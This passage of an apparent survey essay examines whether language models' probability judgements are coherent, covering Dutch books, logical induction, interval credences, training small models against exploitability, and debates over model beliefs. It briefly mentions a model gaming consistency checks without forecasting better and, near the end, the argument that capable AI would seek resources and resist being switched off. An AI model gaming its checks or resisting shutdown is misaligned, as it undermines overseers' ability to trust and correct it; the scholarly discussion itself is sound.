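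The guarantee holds only if the outcomes obey the logical relation used for the repair. Suppose a model gives a 70 per cent chance that courts will block some voting rules and a 10 per cent chance that they will strike the rules down. Someone who mistakes these for the same event will "repair" both answers to 40 per cent. If the courts then block the rules without striking them down, the repair raises the total squared error from 0.10 to 0.52. Something like this may have happened in Kotawala's data. Repair improved the Brier score for negations, for "*A* and *B*" and for groups of exclusive outcomes, but made it slightly worse, by 0.0027, for "*A* or *B*". Kotawala attributes this to a few questions whose recorded outcomes broke the assumed relation, though the change was small enough to be chance.

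The guarantee also covers only the group as a whole, not each answer in it. If forecasts of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain are both changed to 0.5 and it then rains, the forecast for no rain has improved but the forecast for rain has got worse, so someone who only wanted to know about rain would have been better off without the repair.

This helps to explain why GPT-4o-mini's Brier scores didn't reliably improve when Paleka and colleagues adjusted its answers to fit a consistency check. They generated related questions, found the coherent answers that a trader would bet on, and kept only the adjusted answer to the original question. No theorem guaranteed an improvement, because much of the benefit may have gone to the generated questions, which weren't scored.

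A repair can improve the answer to a particular question only if it has information about which of the conflicting answers is wrong. Yuan and colleagues' trained reviser got most of its gain in accuracy from the reasoning behind the forecasts, and FutureSearch's reviewer used knowledge about the world, so neither gain came from coherence alone.

None of this shows that a coherent forecaster is more accurate than an incoherent one. That claim rests on correlations between coherence and accuracy across models, which could weaken if developers began to train models on consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to satisfy the checks without forecasting any better.

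## Can a system with limited computation be made unexploitable?

A model that no opponent could ever exploit would have to give answers that respect every logical relation between the claims, including relations nobody has noticed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The claim is either true in every possible outcome or false in every possible outcome, so a coherent believer must have credence 1 in it if it is true and 0 if it is false. A credence of 0.1 seems sensible for somebody who hasn't calculated the digit, but an opponent who has can make a Dutch book against her.

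No computer program can meet this standard for all of arithmetic. Such a program would have to assign credence 1 to every theorem and 0 to every sentence the axioms refute, and logicians have proved that no program can separate the two.

### Why checking is hard

The problem also arises outside mathematics. In an example from *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger 2019), a doctor thinks that everyone with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60 per cent of patients. For any one patient, the doctor has credence 0.6 in each gene. For each of the three pairs of genes, he also has credence 1 that the patient has at least one gene in the pair. The expected number of genes is 1.8, but his hypothesis requires at least 2. His exploitability is 0.033, and the opponent must bet on all six claims to exploit him, because any five of the credences fit some probability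 distribution.

A computer can check every combination of outcomes for six credences, but 100 unrelated yes-or-no claims have more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many to list.

Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether credences are coherent is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if anyone given a correct solution can check it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Deciding coherence is in NP because any *m* coherent credences fit some distribution that gives positive probability to at most *m* + 1 outcomes. The solution is a short list of those outcomes and their probabilities, which anyone can check by addition.

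An NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as everything else in NP, in the sense that a fast method for solving it would yield fast methods for all the others. The proof for coherence starts from a puzzle that was already known to be NP-complete, which we can describe as an exam timetable. A school wants to fit its exams into three time slots so that no pupil has two exams at once. Consider someone with these credences:

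- 1/3 that any given exam is in any given slot,
- 1 that no exam is in two slots,
- 1 that two exams with a pupil in common are in different slots.

If a timetable without clashes exists, rotating its slots produces two more, and giving each of the three timetables a probability of 1/3 matches all the credences. Conversely, suppose the credences are coherent. An exam's three possible slots are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities of 1/3 add up to 1 and the exam certainly has a slot. Every outcome with a positive probability is then a timetable without clashes. So the credences are coherent exactly when such a timetable exists. The fractions make the problem hard, because if all the credences were 1 or 0, coherence would be easy to check for logical relations this simple.

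No one knows whether any NP-complete problem has a fast solution; this is the P versus NP question. Even if none does, that would rule out only methods that are fast for every set of credences. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method for claims linked only in pairs, as long as the links form no loops. Andrews and Sarkar's stock questions are easy to check because four ranges produce only four outcomes.

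A system can also be coherent without checking its credences for inconsistencies. A forecaster could imagine 1,000 complete scenarios for tomorrow and answer every question with the share of scenarios in which the claim is true. Her answers would always fit a probability distribution. But the scenarios must be possible, and in the school example, finding even one possible scenario requires solving the whole puzzle. The scenarios must also reflect the evidence, or her answers will be coherent but inaccurate.

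### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard that a program can meet even in arithmetic. Each day, a reasoner publishes a credence in every sentence of a formal language and has to trade at those prices, while a theorem prover slowly releases theorems. Traders see the prices and buy or sell bets worth 1 if a sentence is true.

A trader's net worth on a given day depends on which sentences are true, so the standard covers every assignment of truth and falsehood that the theorems released so far allow. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if his net worth under these assignments has no upper limit as the days pass but never falls below some fixed level. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50 every day, and the prover doesn't output a proof of it until day 100. A trader who buys one bet a day risks about 50 before the proof appears. Afterwards every bet he holds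 is worth 1, and he gains another 0.50 each day for ever.

The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trader can exploit it in this way. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its trades on day *n* is at most a fixed power of *n*. Being a logical inductor is a much weaker requirement than having zero exploitability. A logical inductor may be open to a Dutch book and lose money on any particular day, as long as no efficient trader can win an unlimited amount over time while risking a limited amount.

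How the standard values bets matters because the axioms leave some sentences undecided. Suppose *A* and *B* can't both be true, and the axioms prove "*A* or *B*" but can never settle which. If bets paid only when somebody proved the claim, the bets on *A* and on *B* would never pay. A believer with credences of 0.2 in *A*, 0.3 in *B* and 1 in "*A* or *B*" would then face no sure loss. A forum post, *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments*, concludes that if bets may stay unsettled, the Dutch book argument shows only that the credences in *A* and *B* shouldn't add up to *more* than the credence in "*A* or *B*". Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by valuing traders' bets before they pay. At the credences above, ten bets on *A* and ten on *B* cost 5 in total and are worth exactly 10 under every remaining assignment of truth values, so a trader who buys them is already 5 ahead.

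"Logical Induction" builds a logical inductor by combining the efficient traders into a single firm. The firm admits more traders each day and gives each one a small share of its funds and a budget. The reasoner then looks for prices at which the firm's combined trades can gain almost nothing. If a trader could exploit the reasoner, the firm could too, because it would receive a fixed share of that trader's winnings and the budgets would limit its losses on the other traders. Since the reasoner's prices prevent the firm from exploiting it, no efficient trader can exploit it either.

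Suitable prices always exist because traders must respond gradually to changes in price. If they could switch abruptly, a trader could exploit any price for the sentence "my price today is below 0.50" by buying when the price is below 0.50, which makes the sentence true, and selling otherwise. A trader who has to move smoothly from buying to selling will do neither at some price in between.

A logical inductor's prices eventually settle, because a trader could profit without limit from a price that kept rising and falling. The final prices are coherent. More surprisingly, a logical inductor learns patterns before anyone can prove them. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no proof covers every case. Confirming this for the *n*th output may take the theorem prover millions of days. But the logical inductor's price on day *n* for the sentence "the *n*th output is 0, 1 or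 2" approaches 1 as *n* grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these bets well below 1 and wait for them to pay out. If no efficient method can predict the digits of π, its price for "the *n*th digit is a 7" approaches 0.1, which is sensible even though full coherence forbids it.

Nobody can calculate in advance how long this learning will take. Suppose a program could calculate, for any theorem and any level below 1, a deadline by which the theorem's price would have risen above that level. A sentence that missed a deadline couldn't be a theorem, and every sentence that isn't a theorem would eventually miss one, because its price settles below 1. The program could then tell which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, which is impossible.

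Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend their algorithm for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". The standard is also impractical for testing language models. A logical inductor could start with any finite list of prices, so no set of answers from a model could fail the test.

### Smaller books

A tester who needs a result now can instead restrict the bets. Daniel Dragonevskiy's *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* limits how many claims an opponent may combine in one book of bets. With a limit of *k*, the opponent has no guaranteed profit if and only if the system's credences in each permitted group of up to *k* claims fit some probability distribution, which can differ between groups. For any fixed limit, the computation grows only as a power of the number of claims. A thousand claims contain about 166 million groups of three, which a computer can handle.

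Raising the limit makes the test stricter, but a system can pass many of these tests and still be incoherent. The doctor's six credences pass every test up to a limit of five and fail at six. The forecaster with 1,000 scenarios is coherent at every limit, so Dragonevskiy's conclusion that a system with limited computation can only be coherent up to some limit doesn't follow. It is hard, however, to find out whether an arbitrary set of credences is coherent, or to make credences coherent when the claims are linked like the school's exams.

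The opponent's knowledge of logic matters as much as the number of claims. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, each following from the one before, and a model's credence starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 at every step, ending at 0.80. An opponent who understands only single steps can guarantee a profit of 0.005 per unit of total stake. An opponent who has followed the whole proof can guarantee 0.10 per unit by betting on the first and last claims.

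Dragonevskiy adds that too much confidence in the conclusion of an argument also creates a Dutch book. This is true only if another credence limits how high the credence in the conclusion can be. A conclusion can be true even if the premises are false, so someone who is only 60 per cent sure of each premise can coherently be certain of the conclusion.

### Is it worth being a little more coherent?

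Partial repairs can help a system that cannot become fully coherent. Konek summarises Staffel as showing that a suitable move towards coherence makes credences both more accurate and less exploitable. If a believer moves a quarter of the way towards any coherent set of credences, her distance from coherence and her exploitability each fall by at least a quarter. If she moves towards the nearest coherent set in straight-line distance, her total squared error also falls, whatever happens. For instance, if she has credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain and lowers both to 0.575, her exploitability falls from 0.10 to 0.075 and her total squared error from 0.52 to 0.511.

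She doesn't need to know where the nearest fully coherent set is. Dragonevskiy shows that the accuracy guarantee still holds if she corrects only the relations she knows about, using the smallest change in straight-line distance that satisfies them. This also brings her closer, by the same measure, to every fully coherent set. A system with little computing power can therefore fix one pair of answers without moving further from coherence overall.

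This is a reason to repair one's own credences, but it doesn't justify ranking forecasters by how incoherent they are. In the town where it rains on nine days in ten, a forecaster with credence 0.9 in rain and 0.2 in no rain is twice as exploitable as one with credences 0.1 and 0.85, but far more accurate.

A believer who remains slightly incoherent also needs a way to learn from evidence. Conditioning divides one credence by another, which can give a result above 1 if the credences are incoherent. For example, someone with credence 0.2 that her barometer will fall, and 0.25 that it will fall and rain will follow, would get a conditional credence of 1.25 in rain. De Bona and Staffel (2021), in *Updating Incoherent Credences*, extend the diachronic Dutch book argument to people with incoherent credences. They derive from it a property that people should aim for in their updating plans, whether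 or not their starting credences are coherent.

### Interval credences

A believer can also protect herself by committing to an interval instead of a single price. She then buys a bet only at or below the lower end and sells only at or above the upper end. The statistician Peter Walley developed a theory of such intervals in 1991. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* restates his condition for avoiding a sure loss, which is that at least one probability distribution must fit inside all the intervals. If she gives 0.3 to 0.6 for rain and 0.5 to 0.8 for no rain, she avoids a sure loss because probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 fit. If she raises the rain interval to 0.6 to 0.7 and gives 0.5 to 0.6 for no rain, no distribution fits, and she will pay 1.10 for two bets that together return 1.

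Intervals for some claims imply intervals for others. If rain has a probability between 0.6 and 0.7 and wind between 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of both must lie between 0.1 and 0.7. A linear program can find these limits when there are few outcomes. With many outcomes the problem is hard again, because it includes the case of single credences, which are intervals whose ends are equal. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) proves that a related consistency problem, for statements about the upper ends of such intervals, is NP-complete too.

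A model could use a wide probability interval to express ignorance about an obscure footballer's birthday, where a single probability would suggest knowledge it doesn't have. But it could also answer "between 0 and 1" to every question, which would protect it from exploitation and give its users no information. Dragonevskiy conjectures that training could balance a reward for narrow, accurate intervals against a penalty for unjustified precision, but hasn't tested this.

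### Training against Dutch books

The linear program that measures exploitability could also provide a penalty for training. Andrews proposes that a developer invent a set of outcomes, ask the model for credences in various combinations of them, and penalise the largest profit an opponent could guarantee. Nobody has to label answers or wait for events, and a second model could look for questions that expose larger violations. Andrews would ask each question in several wordings and penalise the model if its answers differ. He proposes the penalty as a supplement to other training, because coherent answers reduce it to zero even when they are wrong.

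Dragonevskiy has tried something similar on small models. Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to drop the project if the median exploitability within a question format was below 0.05, and it was for all four models measured. Instead of dropping it, Dragonevskiy trained against two weaknesses noticed after those measurements. The models gave inconsistent credences to a claim and its negation, and they gave different credences to the same claim when the question format changed between Russian and English.

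In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to answer factual questions. Four of the eight training runs also penalised the largest amount an opponent could win from books of two claims. The median exploitability of claims paired with their negations was 0.331 without the penalty and 0.003 with it. But two of the four penalised runs reached low exploitability with credences that no longer tracked the truth, and did no better than chance on questions that required combining facts. Dragonevskiy found that the model collapsed in one of two ways. It either gave every claim a credence of about 0.5 or gave extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts. An opponent limited to books of two claims can't profit from either kind of collapse.

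The second experiment added what Dragonevskiy calls a calibration term, a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth was known. In principle, this term shouldn't conflict with the betting penalty, for the same reason that repairing incoherent forecasts improves their total Brier score. The table compares the untrained model with averages over ten runs of each kind of training.

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and both penalties |
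|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitability, claim and negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Exploitability, across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Exploitability, chains of comparisons (mean) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Correct answers, new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |
| Correct answers, combined facts | 73% | 94% | 91% |

The chains of comparisons are cases such as "*A* is higher than *B*, *B* is higher than *C*, so *A* is higher than *C*". Training never used books of this kind, so the model's lower exploitability on them suggests that it learned more than the pairs it was trained on. Training on facts alone increased all three kinds of exploitability.

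Eight of the ten runs with both penalties avoided collapse by the standard Dragonevskiy had set, and one of the other two narrowly missed it. The calibration term may not fully explain this result, because in this experiment, unlike the first, Dragonevskiy also saved the model every 200 steps and kept the version that did best on a separate set of questions, which would help screen out collapsed versions.

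A later experiment kept the calibration term and removed the betting penalty. Exploitability fell to 0.118 for claims and their negations, but across formats it was 0.137, no better than with facts alone. So the betting penalty made the model more consistent across formats. This fits the paper's two-author theorem, according to which such differences result from text prediction itself.

The results were less stable for a model with 7 billion parameters. The exploitability of claims and negations fell from 0.118 to zero, but one of the four runs collapsed and got only 51 per cent of the facts right. Four more runs with different penalty weights all avoided collapse, but that is too few to show that the problem is solved. The method also worked on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, and most of the benefit carried over to a Russian way of saying "not" that hadn't appeared in training.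 The median exploitability with the new wording was 0.005, compared with 0.126 without the betting penalty and almost zero with the familiar wording.

Near-certainty is a further problem with using exploitability as a target, because answers close to 0 or 1 can pass many checks even when they are unfounded. This helps to explain why Qwen2.5-7B looked so coherent within a single format before this training. In every kind of check, at least nine in ten of its answers were above roughly 0.95 or below 0.05. SmolLM3-3B, from another family, gave much more confident answers about real things than about invented ones, so near-certainty isn't an inevitable result of training a chat model. The calibration term can discourage false certainty about known facts, but Dragonevskiy left out claims about invented things, where near-certainty is least justified.

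Other kinds of training reduce incoherence without constructing Dutch books, and Andrews cites two examples. Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for accurate forecasts, which reduced its violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks even though the training didn't directly target consistency. Rewarding accuracy also gives a model no incentive to answer 0.5 when it could forecast more accurately. Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced violations of the martingale condition by training a model to be consistent with itself. On its own, this kind of target has the same weakness as the betting penalty, since a model whose credences never changed would meet the condition perfectly.

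All of Dragonevskiy's training used claims whose logical relations were known in advance. In ordinary text, an opponent has to find the related claims first, and its computation is limited too. As a first step, Dragonevskiy trained a small network to choose among four genuine books and four decoys, without telling it which were genuine. It learned to put 75 per cent of its stake on the genuine ones, up from about half, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as one trained against a perfect opponent. But the network chose from a prepared list, and nobody has yet shown that it could find the books in free text.

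## Do incoherent answers show that a model lacks beliefs or agency?

Dragonevskiy's betting penalty made small models almost coherent about the claims it covered. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* (2024), argues that no language model can become fully coherent, because predicting the next word inevitably produces answers an opponent can exploit. He thinks this also casts doubt on whether such a system could have beliefs and desires.

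In Goldstein's first example, *A* and *B* can't both be true. When asked whether each claim is true, a model gives the token "yes" a probability of 0.4 for *A*, 0.4 for *B* and 0.8 for "*A* or *B*". If the software always picks the likelier token, which Goldstein calls greedy selection, the model answers no, no and yes. Those answers can't all be right. The probabilities are coherent, so the inconsistency comes only from turning them into yes-or-no answers.

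This may not be much of a fault. Someone watching a ten-horse race could reasonably say "no" when asked in turn whether each horse will win, and "yes" when asked whether any of them will. Philosophers disagree about whether people should assert only what they know or may offer their best guess, and Goldstein doesn't try to settle the matter. His stronger argument concerns answers that are themselves probabilities.

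### Picking the likeliest number

When someone asks a model how likely *A* is, the model assigns a probability to each string that could come next as an answer, such as "30%" or "10%". Goldstein imagines a model that divides its probability among three views about the chances.

| | Weight | *A* | *B* | *A* or *B* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First view | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
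| Third view | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. For *A* and for *B*, the likeliest answer comes from the first view, because the other two disagree with each other. But those two both give 30% for "*A* or *B*", so that answer has a probability of 0.6 and is the likeliest. The model therefore reports 30% for *A*, 40% for *B* and 30% for "*A* or *B*". If it trades bets that pay $100 at those prices, an opponent can sell it bets on *A* and on *B* for $70 in total, buy a bet on "*A* or *B*" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happens, or 0.13 per unit of total stake.

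A person torn between the same three views would average them, and her credences would add up (0.21 + 0.25 = 0.46). Goldstein argues that choosing the most likely answer, unlike averaging, doesn't preserve coherence. He applies the same reasoning to a model's choices between actions to construct a money pump.

The argument rests on two assumptions about token probabilities. One is *semantic coherence*, which requires them to follow the meanings of the sentences, so that "yes" to "is *A* true?" is exactly as likely as "no" to "is *A* false?". The other is that the model is uncertain about claims of likelihood and spreads its probability over several answers. If the first view had more than half the probability, the model would always give that view's answer, and its reports would be coherent.

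If both assumptions held, a user could remove the incoherence by asking each question many times, letting the software sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, and averaging the results, which would approach 21, 25 and 46 per cent. Averaging works less well on real models. If random variation were the only cause of incoherence, averaging ten runs should shrink a typical gap by about two thirds, and the square of the gap by nine tenths. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, averaging ten runs removed less than half of the inconsistency on exclusive claims. Randomness also explained little of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence.

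Much of the incoherence researchers have measured therefore probably isn't the kind Goldstein derives, because the token probabilities themselves don't fit together, which breaks his first assumption. He treats that assumption as an ideal and points out that larger models have come closer to it in one respect. Some models that had learned that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space couldn't answer the question "Who was the first woman in space?", and this failure was rarer in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.

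### Models that reason first

In Goldstein's examples, the model answers immediately. A model that reasons at length could write down the three views, weigh them, and calculate 21 per cent before it replies. With that calculation in its context, "21%" is almost the only sensible continuation. The model still picks one likely token after another, but its answer is the average. Goldstein allows for a similar case, writing that a powerful enough model would have only one possible answer for "*A* or *B*" if the context already gave *A* 30 per cent and *B* 40 per cent.

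This removes the barrier in principle, but it doesn't make models coherent in practice. A model that reasons about *A* in one conversation and *B* in another may consider different views each time, or weigh them differently. Keeling and Street point out that even after step-by-step reasoning, a model might have reported any of several confidences. o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed more than half of Paleka and colleagues' negation checks.

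A tester also cannot assume that the written reasoning produces the answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes research on open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the "thinking steps" had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions. But the other steps did have an effect, and in Filbry and colleagues' protein example, Gemma 4 31B went from badly wrong credences to exactly right ones when it could reason first.

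Tools can make a model's answers more or less consistent. A program that averages the three views gives the same result in every conversation if the model gives it the same inputs, and the model only has to copy the output. But a web search can make separate answers vary more.

Training matters more than either. The training that follows text prediction bears directly on Goldstein's second assumption, though he sets it aside as irrelevant to his argument. If a developer rewards a model for the Brier score of the number it reports, and *A* comes true 21 per cent of the time, the model does best by reporting 21. The reward pushes the model to put nearly all its probability on that number, and a model that did so for every claim would be coherent.

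In reply to a similar suggestion, Goldstein argues that extreme token probabilities go against the spirit of next-word prediction and that training penalises them. This fairly describes a system that only imitates varied text, but it applies much less to one that a developer has rewarded for good forecasts. Even an ordinary chat model can be nearly certain of most of its answers, as Qwen2.5-7B was. Goldstein has found a real way for a next-word predictor to be incoherent, but "never" is too strong.

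### How coherent must a believer be?

Even if models could become coherent, most that researchers have tested are not. Whether this counts against their having beliefs depends on what a belief is.

Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how we could work out what a stranger believes from what she says and does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that both treated coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs at all. For Davidson, an isolated "belief" that didn't fit with the others wouldn't be a belief. Goldstein places Daniel Dennett in the same tradition, which holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they explain its behaviour better than the alternatives do.

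A model seems to need some minimum of coherence to have beliefs. If it strongly affirmed that seven is larger than two and strongly denied that two is smaller than seven, there would be no good way to say what it believed about the two numbers. But the minimum can't be perfect coherence. The strictest version of this requirement attributes beliefs and desires only to creatures whose preferences satisfy all the axioms of decision theory. Goldstein rejects it because it would probably exclude people.

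The best-known human example is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people about Linda, a woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Most thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. If someone had assigned these probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, an opponent could have bet against them and guaranteed a profit of 0.05 per unit of total stake. Nobody concludes from these incoherent answers that the people who gave them had no beliefs about Linda.

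Goldstein answers that human incoherence has a different explanation. People may mostly choose what they expect to be best but occasionally slip, as if they picked at random one time in twenty. Or they may have specific biases that sometimes lead them to choose differently. In both cases, beliefs and desires still explain most of their behavior. He thinks a language model's behavior is better explained by saying that it follows its token probabilities, whatever answers result.

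This contrast is less sharp than he makes it. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgements depart from the rules of probability in systematic, human-like ways. A specific bias is a natural explanation for why GPT-OSS-120B's answers become more exploitable when somebody mentions a gut feeling of 70 per cent.

The two explanations may also be compatible. A complete account of a person's neurons would predict her choices too, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs. If a model gave an answer because it was likely, something belief-like inside the model might be what made it likely. Herrmann and Levinstein make a related point about training. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, and they came to track the truth, at least in some matters, as a by-product. A model trained to predict text might also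 come to track the truth in this way.

Goldstein suggests that a model that behaved coherently as often as people do might satisfy our ordinary idea of a believer. A fair experiment would ask people and models the same questions, and the result could differ from one model to the next. Andrews cites Hagendorff and colleagues (2023), who found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models. On the stock questions, though, several newer models were less coherent than GPT-OSS-120B.

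One can also deny that belief requires coherence. Keeling and Street distinguish two views of credences. On the behaviourist view, credences are just numbers derived from a pattern of consistent choices. On the mentalist view, they are real states that help to cause behaviour. If a model's choices are too inconsistent to yield such numbers, the behaviourist has no credences to attribute to it, but the mentalist can say that it has incoherent ones. Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to models mean them in the mentalist sense, because these researchers present credences as an insight into how a model works.

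### Looking for beliefs inside the model

A model's beliefs might also be coherent even when its answers aren't. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's credence in a claim by how likely the model is to say yes rather than no when asked whether the claim is true. This credence is calculated the way Matta and colleagues did for the tokens "True" and "False", except that every way of saying yes or no counts. By this definition, the model that answers no, no and yes has credences of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, which are coherent.

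Goldstein objects that token probabilities don't function as beliefs. A person's belief that it will rain makes her take an umbrella only because she also wants to stay dry, whereas token probabilities produce text without combining with any desire. He accepts that this isn't decisive, because a network might contain something like credences and desires in its deeper layers. But he adds that even then the outputs would lack the coherence of rational action.

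One of Goldstein's thought experiments counts against that last point. Imagine you are trapped inside a language model and can act only by setting its token probabilities. Goldstein says the software will turn these into bets that lose you money, so your friends outside can't work out your beliefs from the bets. Yet he grants that you are still an agent. If so, incoherent output shows that a system's bets are poor evidence of its beliefs, not that it has none. And the losing bets would be unavoidable only if something prevented you from putting all the probability on coherent answers, which is his second assumption again.

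To find out whether real models contain anything like this, researchers use probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity while it processes a sentence and predict whether the sentence is true. Herrmann and Levinstein tested one such method on common facts, and its accuracy was above 80 per cent. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent. They think it more likely that the probe was detecting something other than truth than that the model mishandled negation.

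They therefore propose four standards for a belief-like representation, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on matters the model ought to know, and coherent, including when claims are reworded or combined. It should also work the same way on every subject, and the model should use it in deciding what to write.

They don't think coherence is enough, since a representation of what most Westerners believe could be nearly as coherent as a representation of what is true. Keeling and Street add that a probe might succeed by detecting the model's desires, if those happened to match the truth. By these standards, incoherence is evidence against a particular candidate for belief, and its strength depends on how large the incoherence is. A conflict of 0.01 among fourteen answers is hardly a reason to reject a candidate that meets the other three standards.

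### Irrational or arational?

Hofweber and colleagues call a toaster *arational*, meaning neither rational nor irrational, because the norms of rationality don't apply to it. They think the same is true of a model that has only learned to predict text. A belief is supposed to be true, but the internal states of such a model only need to help it continue the text correctly. If the text contradicts itself, a model that has learned it well should contradict itself too.

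They argue that this changes when developers train a model to be truthful. Truth can then become a standard for its internal states, and Joyce's accuracy argument applies to them as it does to people. But such a model has been trained both to predict text and to be truthful, so an incoherent answer could be a failure of rationality or a faithful copy of incoherent training text. In a related experiment, the same group trained a model from scratch on text whose degree of incoherence they controlled, and the incoherence of the model's probabilities tracked that of the text. They take this as largely favourable to the idea that rational norms have some effect on models, but one would expect the same result from a model that simply copies its training text.

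Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, draw the more sweeping conclusion that ChatGPT doesn't think. They argue that if it thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature. But if it thinks, it is also not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, spell out the reasoning behind the second premise. Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences run from premises to conclusions that the premises support. They say that any premises ChatGPT had would be about patterns among words, and such premises don't support conclusions about the world.

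Gottlieb and colleagues dispute the first premise, arguing that a bad inference is still an inference. A teacher who finds a faulty step in a pupil's work concludes that the pupil reasoned badly, not that the pupil didn't reason. By the same argument, an irrational model still thinks. This is right about ordinary mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang had a more extreme case in mind, a supposed thinker that *never* responds correctly to its evidence. The pupil presumably got other steps right. Davidson's worry would still apply to a creature that got nothing right, because nothing would show that it was reasoning at all. The coherence tests don't show that language models are anywhere near that extreme.

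Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that models, if they think at all, only associate one idea with another. Someone who was once sick after eating a certain fish may similarly feel ill at its smell, even after learning that the fish wasn't to blame. Their test for association is whether it can be changed only by more conditioning, and not by reasons. Further training on text looks like conditioning because it weakens a link by showing the first item without the second. Low ratings from human judges also look like conditioning because they attach a penalty to the link.

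Conversation is the hard case for their view, because a model will change its answer when a user tells it that Baltimore isn't in Texas. They reply that the user hasn't given the model a reason it can act on. They argue that the model would have to believe a reason to act on it, and that its beliefs would be stored in its weights, which don't change during a conversation.

This reply assumes that nothing in the context could be a belief. But a model's context holds what it has just learned, which guides what it writes next. Gottlieb and colleagues grant that when a model picks up a new rule from a few examples in its context, this doesn't look much like association. The argument is therefore better support for the claim that the weights acquire no beliefs during a conversation than for the claim that nothing does.

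### The model and the conversation

Goldstein considers whether the agent is the conversation. His examples ask the model each question separately, but he finds no barrier in principle to coherence when the model can see its earlier answers. The tests that compared separate chats with single ones are consistent with this. If the agent is the conversation, the same weights could produce different agents in different conversations.

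The order of the questions could determine what such an agent thinks, as with the forecasts for rain and no rain in a single chat. If the user first asks Goldstein's model about *A*, it gives *A* 30 per cent, which commits it to the first view and so to 70 per cent for "*A* or *B*". If the user first asks about "*A* or *B*", the model gives that 30 per cent instead.

Goldstein compares this to "resolute" choice, in which someone sticks to an earlier decision even when she now prefers something else. He leaves open whether a conversation like this involves coherent beliefs that the first answers created, or incoherent beliefs that those answers override. The second reading is more natural if the user has supplied no evidence, because a question about *A* isn't evidence for or against *A*. The first is more plausible for a long piece of work in which the model gathers evidence, draws conclusions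 and relies on them later. A tester can't distinguish the two cases by the coherence of the answers, but may be able to by what the model does when new evidence contradicts something it said earlier.

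## Do coherent credences make a system goal-directed?

A spreadsheet of weather records can give the share of past days with rain as its credence in rain, and the share without rain as its credence in no rain. These credences always add up to 1, so nobody can make a Dutch book against the spreadsheet, even though it has no goals.

A system is *goal-directed* if it reliably acts to bring about certain outcomes across varied circumstances. Its credences don't determine which outcomes those are, or whether there are any, and it can gain a goal without its credences changing. Suppose two systems both have credence 0.9 that a warehouse will burn down if someone leaves a heater on, and 0.01 that it will otherwise, but one works to prevent a fire and the other works to start one. If they also share the rest of their credences and state them honestly, they will be equally exploitable on every set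 of questions.

A well-known argument holds that advanced AI systems will have something like goals because they will avoid sure losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that an agent which doesn't act as an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes give up things it values for nothing. On his view, a sufficiently capable system wouldn't do this in ways people could spot, so it would look to us like an expected-utility maximiser. People who worry about this often add that such systems would also seek resources and resist being switched off, since both help with almost any goal. A Dutch book isn't enough to support this argument, which has to cover preferences as well as credences.

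### Going round in circles

A *money pump* is a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off for certain, even though each trade is acceptable by the agent's own preferences. Suppose a traveller prefers Athens to Berlin, Berlin to Cairo, and Cairo to Athens. She has a ticket to Athens. A dealer swaps it for a ticket to Cairo, then swaps that for one to Berlin, and then swaps that for one to Athens, charging her €1 each time. She ends up with the same ticket and €3 less. Nothing in this example is uncertain, so coherent credences wouldn't have helped her.

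If she knows that the dealer will offer each swap only once, she could protect herself by thinking ahead. She can see that accepting Berlin would lead her to accept Athens. Since she prefers Cairo to Athens, she stops at Cairo, having paid €1 for a trip she likes better.

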